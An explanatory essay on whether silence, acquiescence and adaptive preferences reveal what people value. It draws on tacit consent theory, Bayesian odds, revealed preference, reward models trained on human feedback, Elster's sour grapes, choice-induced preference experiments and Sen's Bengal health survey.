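# Does silence or acquiescence reveal what people value? Adaptive preferences and the inference of values from feedback

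## When silence counts as evidence of what a person values

People judge what others value partly from what others let pass. A diner finishes a dish without complaint, a citizen obeys a government she never voted for, and a chatbot's user reads an answer and moves on without rating it. Silence here means not objecting, praising, rating or correcting when one could have. Acquiescence means going along with an outcome, or agreeing with a statement, without showing that one endorses it. Political philosophers and economists have long studied how well either indicates a person's values, and the question now also arises in machine learning, where engineers train systems on people's reactions. Both are hard to interpret because people also keep quiet when they are afraid, busy or badly informed, and some have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

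Suppose a landlord tells the 200 tenants of a building that from November the heating will go off at nine in the evening instead of eleven. Anyone who objects should write to him within two weeks. One tenant, a retired bus driver, does not write. Any of the following could explain it:

- She endorses the change. The rent will rise more slowly, and she would take that trade.
- She is indifferent, because she goes to bed at eight.
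- She is resigned. She wants the two hours of heat but expects the landlord to do as he likes.
- She is afraid, since her lease comes up for renewal in the spring.
- Objecting takes too much effort. The landlord wants a typed letter, and her hands are bad.
- She is ignorant, either of the outcome (the notice is still under a pile of post) or of the alternatives (nobody has mentioned that a better boiler would save the same money with the heat on).
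- Her desire has adapted. After forty years in cold flats she no longer wants a warm one.

Several of these can hold at once, and she may not know herself which of them did the work.

The landlord might want to know whether his tenant has lost her right to complain when January comes. He might also want to know whether she thinks the new hours are a good arrangement, or would think so if she looked into it. Silence can bind a person without being evidence of what she values, or the reverse. This section is about silence as evidence, but philosophers studied binding silence first, and much of what they found applies here too.

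### Silence as consent

John Locke gave the classic account of tacit consent, the consent a person gives without expressing it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels on the highway. But someone who has consented only tacitly is no longer bound once he gives up the land or leaves, and he needs to make an express promise to become a member of the country, even if he lives quietly under its laws. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) describes Locke as stretching the notion of tacit consent too far.

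David Hume replied to Locke some sixty years later in *Of the Original Contract*. He argued that a person can tacitly consent only if he believes the matter depends on his choice, and that people born under a settled government believe they owe it allegiance by birth. Most of them could not leave anyway. A poor artisan knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared saying that such a person consents by staying to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though others carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume accepted one fairly good case of tacit consent, the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

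Hume's essay also gives an early list of reasons why people acquiesce. Under a new government they obey from fear and necessity; after some generations they obey from habit, and most never ask where the authority came from. Hume did not doubt that most of the nation's ten million people willingly accepted the change of monarch in the English Revolution of 1688. But nobody had left the matter to their choice, and the new regime punished anyone who refused. People can therefore willingly accept something they had no choice about, and an observer who sees only their obedience cannot tell how much of it was willing.

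The political philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), asked what it takes for silence to be consent at all. In his example a company chairman announces that the next board meeting, with compulsory attendance, will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented, Simmons thought, so long as the situation meets five conditions, which Busbee (2023), in *Tacit Consent*, quotes and which come to this:

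1. The situation plainly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and she knows how to object.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for her.

Simmons illustrated a breach of his conditions for tacit consent with a board whose members can object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow (*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*). His later encyclopedia entry, *Consent* (1998), also requires binding consent to be voluntary, which excludes coercion, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Simmons accepted that, by the standards of his 1976 paper, very few citizens have ever tacitly consented to their governments. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, proposes to drop Locke's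 appeal to residence and define tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which again makes silence central to a theory of legitimacy.

In Simmons's sense, a person can consent to something without approving of it. A board member who keeps quiet because he would hate to be the only dissenter has still consented. In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward imagines a member who was daydreaming when the chairman spoke. Simmons had called it absurd that anyone could give binding consent without intending to, but Edward thinks the daydreamer may well be obliged to attend on Tuesday, since it was his own fault that he missed the question. Whether or not he is obliged, his silence is no evidence of how he feels about Tuesdays. Simmons also distinguished consent from acts that only indicate that a person would consent if asked. These acts don't bind her, but they are the kind of evidence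 an observer of her values would look for.

Still, Simmons's list is useful to that observer. A tenant who knows about the change, can object easily and has little to fear will probably object if she minds, so each condition that holds makes a rival explanation of her silence less likely. But on Simmons's list only *extremely* bad consequences of dissent rule out consent. Much milder ones will keep people quiet, so someone who wants evidence of what the tenant values should require more safety than someone who wants a binding agreement. Even if all five conditions hold, the tenant could be resigned, indifferent or long since used to the cold.

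### From silence to preference, from preference to considered value

Inferring the tenant's values from her silence takes two steps. The first is to infer her present preference, meaning how she now ranks the new heating hours against the old. The second is to infer from that preference her considered value, meaning what she would stand by after reflection, with the relevant information and a fair view of the alternatives.

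A tenant who stays silent because she is afraid, resigned or put off by the effort of replying still wants her two hours of heat, so we cannot infer her preference from her silence. We also cannot infer it if she has not read the notice, and if she is indifferent, she has no preference to infer. Many of these problems could be fixed in principle. A secret ballot on a prepaid card, with a result that the landlord has promised to follow, would deal with the fear and most of the effort, and would give the resigned tenant a reason to answer.

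The same ballot would not help a tenant who has never heard of the better boiler. She prefers the new hours to a higher rent, and she would tick that box in any ballot. But we can't infer her considered values from that preference, because she compared only two of the three options. Adaptive preferences can undermine the same inference. These are preferences shaped by the options that are open to a person, or that seem to be. Accounts differ on whether and why this makes them suspect. Jon Elster's account begins with Aesop's fox and the grapes.

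An observer can easily confuse resignation with adaptation. Offering the two hours back at no cost would distinguish them fairly well, since the resigned tenant would accept at once and the adapted one would be indifferent. The offer would not show whether that indifference is her considered view, because she may have thought about comfort for years and concluded that it matters less than people say.

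More generally, people may not have a ready-made ranking to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so preferences are not the most basic part of what a person cares about. If that is right, the bus driver may have had no opinion about heating hours until the notice came, and a differently worded notice might have produced a different opinion.

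### How far silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the rule of probability for revising a belief when evidence comes in. It has a convenient form in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{approves}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{disapproves}\mid\text{silent})}=\frac{P(\text{approves})}{P(\text{disapproves})}\times\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{approves})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{disapproves})}$$

The fraction on the left gives the odds after the observation, and the first fraction on the right gives the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of silence if the tenant approves divided by the probability of silence if she disapproves. The denominator matters as much as the numerator, so we can't conclude that a silent tenant is probably content just because contented people rarely complain. We also need to know how often discontented people stay silent.

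Suppose that half of the 200 tenants approve of the new hours, and that 95% of those who approve and 80% of those who disapprove stay silent. Then 95 of the silent tenants approve and 80 do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so a tenant's silence raises the probability that she approves from 50% to about 54%. But the landlord has received only 25 letters, and he could easily believe that seven-eighths of the building approves. A letter is much stronger evidence than silence. Even before he reads it, it changes the odds that the tenant approves by a factor of 0.05/0.20, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

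These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If tenants could object by ticking a box anonymously, and only 20% of the unhappy ones kept quiet, a silent tenant would be 83% likely to approve. Silence can also count against approval. In a building where grateful tenants often send a note, so that 60% of the happy tenants and 90% of the unhappy ones stay silent, a silent tenant is only 40% likely to approve.

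Dividing everyone into approvers and disapprovers leaves out the indifferent, who have the least reason to write. Suppose each of the three groups makes up a third of the tenants, and 99% of the indifferent stay silent, while the rates for approvers and disapprovers remain 95% and 80%. A silent tenant then has a 36% chance of being indifferent, a 35% chance of approving and a 29% chance of disapproving, so silence does little to distinguish the three groups.

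Evidence from silence also accumulates slowly when the silences share a cause. Ten independent silences, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise even odds to more than five to one, a probability of 85%. But the lease and the bad hands that kept the bus driver quiet in November are still there in December, so ten months without a letter may be scarcely more evidence than one. Silences can also depend on each other across people. Hume observed that a usurper's own helpers may wish for his fall, but he is protected because none of them knows what the others intend. Each person's silence then helps keep others quiet, so counting silent people as supporters will overstate the support.

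The argument so far concerns only what tenants prefer now. Suppose further that seven in ten of the tenants who approve would still approve after hearing about the boiler, and that one in ten of those who disapprove would change their minds. The chance that a tenant would approve on reflection is then 40% before we learn whether she kept silent. If we assume that silence bears on her considered value only through her present preference, learning that she kept silent raises that chance only to about 43%, because silence is weak evidence of her present preference.

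### Revealed preference and the motive behind a choice

Economists have a method, called revealed preference, that appears to avoid guessing about minds because it reads a person's preferences off her choices. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, credits Paul Samuelson, whose first paper on the subject dates from 1938, with introducing the concept against the prevailing doctrine of ordinal utility, on which consumers can rank their satisfactions without measuring them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts revealed preference with older models, which begin with a preference, such as one for whatever gives more pleasure, and derive the choice from it. Revealed preference theorists begin with the choice and treat the preference ordering as a formal description of it, so consistency becomes a property of the choices themselves, whatever the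 motive. Their best-known test of consistency, the weak axiom, requires that someone who picks *x* when she could have had *y* never picks *y* when she could have had *x*.

The bus driver could have written to her landlord, and she did not. Strictly, her choice reveals only that she ranked not writing above writing, given the effort of typing, the landlord's temper and the slim chance that a letter would change his mind. To infer her ranking of heating hours from this ranking of acts, an economist has to assume that those considerations did not affect her decision, but they are often the main reasons a person stays silent.

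Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, made the general objection in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and in *Rational Fools* (1977). According to the account of his argument in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, saying that behaviour reveals a preference already assumes a mental state behind the behaviour. Whether the behaviour expresses that state is an empirical matter, and a person may act to conceal what she wants. In a passage from *Rational Fools* that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen wrote that someone who never needed to distinguish her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she ought to do and her actual choices "must be a bit of a fool", and he complained that economists use a single ordering to represent all four.

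A defender of revealed preference can answer part of this. Choosing means giving something up, so choices are better evidence than talk, and an observer who doubts a motive can change the circumstances and see whether the choice changes too. If the tenants object as soon as the ballot is secret, fear was keeping them quiet. That seems right, and much careful empirical work proceeds this way. But the observer still needs assumptions about how people go wrong when they choose, and those have to come from something other than the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even an observer who favours the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot rule out absurd alternatives that fit the same behaviour, such as that she is doing her best to frustrate her own preferences.

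### Human feedback and reward models

Engineers who train chatbots rely on a close relative of revealed preference. Human feedback, in their sense, covers the ratings, comparisons, corrections and reactions from which a machine learns what people want. In the standard procedure, which Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, sets out in a lecture, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, because judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one. The engineers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a score according to how much it predicts people will approve. They adjust it until the gap between two scores predicts how often people pick one answer over the other. The usual formula, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is

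$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split; a lead of one point predicts that people pick *A* about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The engineers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, to produce answers that score highly.

This formula allows only for random mistakes. It is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, in which a person usually chooses the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people depart from their best choice in systematic ways. If a rater always leans towards the more confident-sounding answer, the fitted scores will include that habit as though it were a preference.

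How engineers ask for feedback also determines what indifference and silence can show. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, used for an early version of the chatbot Claude, that had no midpoint, so a rater with no opinion still had to lean one way. Other interfaces let raters call a tie. When a public product has a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, users can ignore it for any reason or none, so most of the causes of silence listed in the heating case apply again. Even people whose job is to teach a machine mean different things when they withhold feedback.

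Sen's complaint also applies to the single score. Lambert says it compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the rater's culture and the interface she used. He also asks whether paid raters apply their own values or the job's instructions, which the comparison does not record. Two raters leave identical data if one picks an answer because it is correct and the other picks it because it is long.

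## The fox and the grapes: ceasing to want what is out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps at some grapes on a high vine, fails to reach them, and walks off saying that they are sour. Jean de La Fontaine's seventeenth-century French version ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. A grower who had trained his vine out of the fox's reach would probably agree that it did. He would hear no objection, and if he asked the fox, it would tell him that the grapes weren't worth having.

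In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) used this story to object to utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox does not want the grapes, so by their standard being excluded from them does not reduce his welfare. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them. In the title chapter (reissued in 2016), Elster asks why individual wants should decide between options when the process that produced those wants may already have determined the choice.

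Suppose a fence around the vine is worth 6 units to the grower, and the grapes are worth 10 to the fox. If the grower adds up both their wants before building, he should not build the fence, because the fox would lose more than the grower would gain. He builds it anyway, and the fox adapts until the grapes are worth nothing to him. By the same method, the grower should now keep the fence, because he would lose 6 units by removing it and nobody would benefit. Anyone who expects people to adapt can therefore get a policy approved by imposing it first and asking them afterwards.

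Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, separates two objections to the rule that we should satisfy people's wants. The first is that if wants adapt without limit, every policy ends up satisfying them, so the rule gives no guidance. The second is that even where the rule gives an answer, the answer seems wrong, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

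A utilitarian could reply by counting what the fox would want if the grapes were within reach. But the utilitarian would then no longer be working from the wants people actually have. They would also have to decide which changes of mind to disregard, because people who lose access to something sometimes have good reasons to stop wanting it.

### Six ways to stop wanting something

Elster kept adaptation apart from several things that resemble it. Take a violinist who has failed three orchestral auditions and who, by the spring, no longer wants a place in an orchestra. (She is an illustration, not one of his cases.) Any of these could be her history:

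- The wish faded because the posts were closed to her, and she never noticed it fading. This is an adaptive preference. Elster attributed it to a drive that works behind a person's back.
- She accepted that no orchestra would take her and set out to care about teaching instead. She took on pupils and stayed away from concerts that made her envious. Elster called this character planning, and Stoics and Buddhists recommend versions of it.
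- An orchestra hired her as a substitute for a season and she found that she hated touring. She learned from experience.
- Back in the autumn she decided that more auditions would be bad for her, so she sold her good violin to put them out of the question. This is precommitment. Her preference came first and she arranged her options to fit it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.
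- The head of a music school wanted a cheap teacher and spent months telling her that orchestras ruin players. He manipulated her. Adaptation needs no such person, a point Elster pressed against the political theorist Steven Lukes.
- She has come to believe that the orchestras are badly run and the conductors are frauds. She would still love a place in a good one. This is rationalization: her belief about the object has changed, and her desire has not.

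Read literally, the fable belongs with the last of these. The fox says that the grapes are sour, which is false, and nothing suggests that he has stopped wanting sweet ones. Holton points out that the title case is therefore slightly inaccurate. If the fox had simply stopped wanting grapes, he would not be mistaken about them. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm makes the related point that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by exposing the illusion in his desire rather than through an illusion about the grapes.

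If the violinist has rationalized, accurate information about the orchestra could lead her to apply for the next vacancy, but if her desire has adapted, she may know all about orchestras and still not apply. If she stays silent, an observer can correctly infer in both cases that she doesn't now want the job, but it would be rash to infer that orchestral life is worth little to her on reflection. Her silence is much better evidence of that if she spent the season on tour, because then she has tried what she is turning down.

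Character planning is a harder case. The planner has reflected, so her silence does express something she endorses, namely a way of living without an option she can't have. But she may never have asked herself whether she would teach or play if she could do either, and an observer learns little from her contentment about which she would choose. Elster came to think he had been too enthusiastic about planning in his earlier work, and the preface to *Sour Grapes* refers to the hubris of the idea that people can master their own souls.

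### Reversal and other signs of adaptation

Elster offered some signs that distinguish adaptation from similar processes. Adapted preferences tend to overshoot. The violinist comes to despise orchestral playing, when it would have been enough not to mind missing it, whereas a planner tries to make her wants fit what she can get. Adaptation also usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, while planning usually works by finding more to like in what is available. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, treats these contrasts as descriptions of typical cases rather than as definitions. That seems the charitable reading, since a determined planner could easily overshoot too.

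The more useful test is whether the preference reverses when the options change. Elster thought that a preference formed by adaptation would reverse, while one formed by learning would not. The violinist who hated touring will still say no if an orchestra offers her a post. If she stopped wanting a post only because none were open to her, the wish should return some time after they open again.

If the retired bus driver shrugs when her landlord offers to restore the two hours of heat, he can't yet tell whether her indifference comes from adaptation or from a considered view. To find out, he would have to leave the heat on for a couple of winters and then propose cutting it again. If she objects this time, adaptation explains her earlier indifference better than a considered view does.

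Even then he has learned only that her preference changes with her circumstances. He still doesn't know which preference she would endorse, because she may have adapted to warmth just as she once adapted to cold. And if her preference doesn't reverse, that doesn't prove she learned something. A violinist who hasn't practised for ten years may turn down a post because she can no longer play well enough, and she may have lost her old wish for good without having learned anything.

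### Colburn on covert influence

Even if the landlord establishes that his tenant's indifference is adaptive, Elster still had to explain what is wrong with that. His answer was that adaptation undermines autonomy, which he wanted to be the standard for desires, as good judgement of the evidence is for beliefs. He considered several definitions of autonomy, found none satisfactory, and settled for treating it as a "mere residual", meaning the desires left after we set aside those produced by a short list of irrational processes.

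Colburn objects that this is circular, because Elster used the list to say what autonomy is, but we need to know what autonomy is to explain why adaptation belongs on the list. This problem matters most where Elster wanted to condemn adaptation and approve of character planning. Both begin with a belief that some option is closed and end with a changed preference, so he needed a principled difference between them. Colburn finds three possible differences in Elster's book and rejects all three.

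Elster distinguished adaptation from planning in three ways, each open to objection. He contrasted a purely causal process with a conscious strategy, but conscious strategies have causes too. He also suggested that adaptation is unconscious and planning conscious, but people come to want food and sleep without consciously producing those wants, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. Finally, he contrasted drives with meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife brought up to be obedient does not want to wash the dishes and also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If her wish to be obedient prevails, a meta-preference has shaped her desires, but that meta-preference may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

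Colburn's own proposal starts from a positive account of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. The first is endorsement, which means that the person would judge the thing valuable if she reflected, whether or not she actually has. The second is independence, which requires that nothing has interfered with the reflection in a way that makes the decision less her own. Covert influence is one such interference. Colburn calls an influence on a preference covert if it could not explain that preference once the person knew about it.

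Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too fast for anyone to notice, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find some other reason to want ice cream or see the desire as an alien craving. Colburn thinks the fox is in the same position, because it can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that it believes this only because it can't reach them. Character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires, doesn't have this problem because she knows from the start what she is doing.

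Colburn's definition improves on Elster's "unconscious". It doesn't count the effects of hunger and sleep as adaptive preferences, and it gives a reason to object to the fox's change of mind. But the argument works best when the fox has rationalized and so has a false belief. A belief about the grapes is supposed to be true of them, so learning that it isn't is a reason to drop it. A lost desire isn't true or false, so this reason doesn't apply to it. The bus driver might cheerfully tell visitors that after forty years in cold flats you stop minding. She knows the cause and still doesn't want the heat. Colburn could say that her preference has stopped being adaptive now that she sees where it came from and doesn't object. But her indifference didn't change when she noticed its cause, and it's odd if noticing made all the difference to its standing. Some philosophers would go further than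 Colburn and defend such preferences as they stand, as Donald Bruckner does in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009).

Deliberate planning also raises a problem for Colburn's account. He acknowledges a worry, raised by the philosopher David Zimmerman, about people who deliberately extinguish their desires because they have so few options left. A prisoner who trains himself to stop wanting to go outdoors isn't under covert influence, and he may be exercising about as much autonomy as a cell permits. Yet his eventual silence about the exercise yard is very poor evidence that he would choose to stay in if the door were open. Colburn has made progress on the question he set out to answer, which is why adaptation is bad for the person who adapts. But someone trying to learn what a person values needs to know whether the preference depends on the option being unavailable, and it can do so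 even when the person is fully aware of it.

### Brehm's experiment and a statistical objection

The argument so far assumes that people stop wanting what they cannot have. The evidence psychologists usually cite first is an experiment Jack Brehm published in 1956. He asked women to rate a set of household appliances, let each of them choose between two, and then asked for the ratings again. Ratings of the chosen appliance tended to rise, and ratings of the rejected one tended to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives. The standard explanation is that people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when they have chosen one thing but still see the merits of the other, and they relieve it by changing how much they like the two.

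Brehm's participants were in a somewhat different position from the fox, since a woman went without the toaster only because she had turned it down. But the result became the main laboratory evidence that people adjust their preferences to what they have ended up with, and dozens of later studies repeated it.

Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. The simplest illustration is their reanalysis of a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys choosing between stickers or sweets. A child seems to like three items, A, B and C, equally. She picks A over B, and then the experimenter offers her B or C. The original researchers reasoned that a child whose preferences hadn't changed would pick B half the time. The children picked it only 37% of the time, apparently because rejecting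 B had made them like it less.

Chen and Risen pointed out that children who never changed their minds should pick B over C about a third of the time, not half. If each child has a slight, stable ranking of the three items, a child who picks A over B probably holds the ranking ABC, ACB or CAB. C beats B in two of those three, so the observed 37% is close to what stable preferences would produce. In the comparison group, where the experimenter handed over the first item, children picked B 53% of the time. This is also weak evidence against sour grapes in this setting, since those children had gone without B too and showed no sign of liking it less.

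The proof for Brehm's own design follows the same idea. A participant first rates item A above item B by $D$ points. Let $G$ be the gap between A and B in her second rating. If she chose A, her spread is $G-D$; if she chose B, it is $D-G$. Assume that her preferences are perfectly stable, and that both her ratings and her choices reflect them with some random error. Chen and Risen then argued as follows:

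1. Since preferences are stable, the second gap averages $D$ across all participants.
2. Choices partly follow preferences. Participants who chose A therefore like it more, relative to B, than those who chose B do, so the average second gap is larger among them.
3. The averages of the two groups, weighted by their size, have to come to $D$. One must lie above $D$ and the other below it:

$$E[G\mid A\text{ chosen}]>D>E[G\mid B\text{ chosen}]$$

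4. So $G-D$ is positive on average for those who chose A, and $D-G$ is positive on average for those who chose B. The experimenter records a spread, and nobody has changed her mind.

Adding a comparison group that rates the items twice without choosing doesn't help in the usual version of the design. Experimenters often dropped participants who chose their lower-rated item, about a quarter of the group that made a choice. They couldn't drop the matching people from the comparison group because they never found out what those people would have chosen.

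*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the theorem is false as stated, because its first step is mistaken. When an experimenter selects pairs that a participant rated $D$ points apart, some of that gap is likely to be error that won't recur when she rates the items again. In the paper's most extreme example, a participant rates two items 5 and 0. Ratings there can be off by at most one point, and given the values the items can have, the true values must be 4 and 1. Her second ratings will therefore average three points apart, not five.

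Without the first step, the spread can be positive or negative. In Alós-Ferrer and Shi's model, each rating has a small probability of being one point too high or too low, and people occasionally choose the item they like less. If all of these error rates are 10%, stable preferences produce an average spread of about +0.27 points for items whose first ratings were equal. If the generally better item was first rated two points higher, the spread is about −0.13. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also proved that, under mild assumptions, the false spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal.

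Alós-Ferrer and Shi draw a more moderate conclusion than Chen and Risen. Everyone agrees that a single study of Brehm's kind cannot show that preferences changed. But stable preferences would sometimes produce a negative spread, and decades of studies have reported positive ones. Alós-Ferrer and Shi take this as a sign of some real effect, though they admit that journals may not have published the negative results. Dissonance researchers also prefer pairs that start close together, where the false spread is most likely to be positive, so the older studies alone don't seem to settle much.

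### Experiments that control for the choice

To remedy this, Chen and Risen found out what the comparison group would have chosen. They asked 80 people in Chicago to rank fifteen art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all the prints again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice. In the group that chose first, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 ranks. In the group that chose last, the print they would later choose and the one they would reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 ranks. The difference between the groups was well within what chance could produce.

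Participants in that study made twelve choices and knew they would take home only one poster, so they may have had little to rationalize. In a second study, with 100 people, every choice was certain to count. The spread was 1.94 ranks in the group that chose first and 0.94 in the group that chose last, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). On those figures, about half of the apparent effect existed before the choice.

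Other researchers have run experiments in which people's choices can't reveal a hidden preference between the items they rate. In the blind-choice experiments that Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe, the experimenter fixes the outcome in advance and leads participants to believe that they chose it. Their ratings still spread. In another design, the experimenter randomly picks one item for a person to choose and another for her to reject. She then chooses between the first item and something she dislikes, and between the second and something she loves, so her own preferences lead her to choose the first and reject the second. The ratings spread in this design too.

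*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the analysis found no evidence that selective publication explained it. In a simple comparison of two groups, an effect of this size means that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people rated holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them and rated them again, and the changes in their ratings were still there two and a half to three years later.

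Not all the recent evidence supports this. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large preregistered online experiment with real incentives and found no sign that merely choosing something makes it more desirable, at least for decisions under risk. In related dissonance experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the classic finding is that they move towards the essay's position if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment across many laboratories, and their results cast doubt on whether the method gives robust evidence of dissonance. In a reply to critics, *When replication fails* (2024), they agree that this does not refute dissonance theory.

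Choosing probably shifts preferences a little, most clearly between things a person already liked about equally. The meta-analysis is decent evidence for this shift but weaker evidence that dissonance causes it, since people might also work out what they like by noticing what they picked.

### When someone else closes the option

The fox did not turn the grapes down, so experiments on failure and on imposed policies come closer to his case. In 2020 the psychologists Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent published experiments on how people value a goal after missing it. They gave participants a test, then falsely told some that they had done badly and others that they had done well. Those who thought they had failed expected less happiness from a top score next time than the others did. When participants then received a top score, both groups were about equally pleased.

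This is roughly Elster's reversal test, and the fox fails it because he enjoys the grapes once he has them. But the participants had mispredicted their own pleasure, and on Elster's scheme such a mistaken belief about the goal is closer to rationalization than to a lost desire. Anyone who took their low predictions as evidence of what success was worth to them would have been wrong.

Kristin Laurin's 2018 field studies concern acquiescence more directly. She questioned San Franciscans about a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians about new limits on smoking, and Americans about Donald Trump's presidency, just before and just after each took effect. Each time, she found more rationalization afterwards. People had known for some time what was coming, and they can't have learned much about the merits of a bottle ban in its first few days, so the shift more likely came from the change becoming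 a fact than from experience of it. A landlord who surveys his tenants the week after he cuts the heating should therefore expect more approval than he would have found the week before, and he should not attribute the difference to the merits of his plan. A comparison over a few days cannot show whether people would have changed back if the city had dropped the ban, so it leaves open whether their desires had adapted or only their opinions of the policy.

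Acceptance is thus weaker evidence of what people value when they have been excluded from an option than when they still have it. Some people who would have wanted the thing will now sincerely say that they don't, and their number depends a good deal on how much they wanted it. The measured shifts are modest, and most involve things like art prints and holidays, where a small change in preference can reverse a ranking. Nothing in these experiments suggests that starving people stop wanting food because they can't get it. If someone has lost something she badly needed and says nothing, resignation or fear is at least as good a first guess as adaptation. The experiments also reveal very little about people who have gone without for most of their lives, since even the holiday study, which is long for this research, followed its participants for only three years.

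## Widows in Bengal who did not report ill health

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, investigators from the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the health of villagers at Singur, near Calcutta. These villagers had been deprived for far longer than anyone in the experiments on sour grapes. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes the survey as India's first survey of public health.

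Amartya Sen made one comparison from it famous. In *Objectivity and Position*, a 1992 lecture at the University of Kansas, Sen reported that widows had hardly ever said they were in "indifferent health", whereas widowers had complained of it massively. "Indifferent" here has its older sense of middling or not very good. Because the term doesn't name a disease, a villager had to compare how she felt with some idea of how she ought to feel. Sen gave no percentages or group sizes in the lecture, but referred his audience to an appendix of his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The gap was large, but its exact size can't be determined from the lecture alone, and the comparison comes from one rural area in a very bad period.

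Sen believed the widows were used to being ill, so he thought an official would have been wrong to take the answers at face value and send the doctor to the widowers rather than the widows.

### Four explanations of the silence

Sen attributes the widows' answers to adapted standards. He wrote of Indian women accepting greater discomfort and illness as part of the prevailing way of life. A woman who has had a fever every monsoon since childhood may consider it normal for the season. She could still wish the fevers would stop, so an adapted standard is not by itself an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

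Another explanation is that the widows lacked medical knowledge. Sen emphasized the role of such knowledge when he compared Indian states. Kerala had a life expectancy of more than 70 years, compared with 57 for India as a whole, but it also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had very high death rates and very low rates of reported illness. Americans reported higher rates of most diseases than Keralans did. Sen argued that schooling and regular visits to a doctor make people both healthier and better at noticing what is wrong with them.

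Data on individuals fit this less well. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Subramanian and others, who found that Indians with no formal education reported more illness than those with more schooling (odds ratio 1.49). Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern by social and economic status in a 2014 national survey. Within Kerala, though, an earlier study found that the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report an illness than the lowest.

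The first two results rule out the idea that uneducated people report less illness overall, but not that they under-report it. Suppose that 40% of uneducated people are ill and half of them say so, while 15% of educated people are ill and nine in ten of them say so. Then 20% of uneducated people report an illness, compared with 13.5% of educated people, even though the uneducated leave out a larger share of their illnesses. Still, lack of knowledge seems a weak explanation for the gap at Singur, because widows and widowers there lived in the same villages, within reach of the same clinics. The women had probably had less schooling, but few of the men can have had much either.

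A third possibility is that the widows knew they were unwell and didn't say so. Custom expected a Hindu widow to live austerely, and many people thought her presence unlucky. She often depended on a son or brother for support. Complaining to a stranger, perhaps with her daughter-in-law listening, was risky and had no obvious benefit. She may not even have answered for herself. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in Indian health surveys one member of a household often answers for another, and Sen does not say in his lecture who answered the questions about the widows of Singur. If a son reported that his mother was fine, the survey recorded his answer rather than hers.

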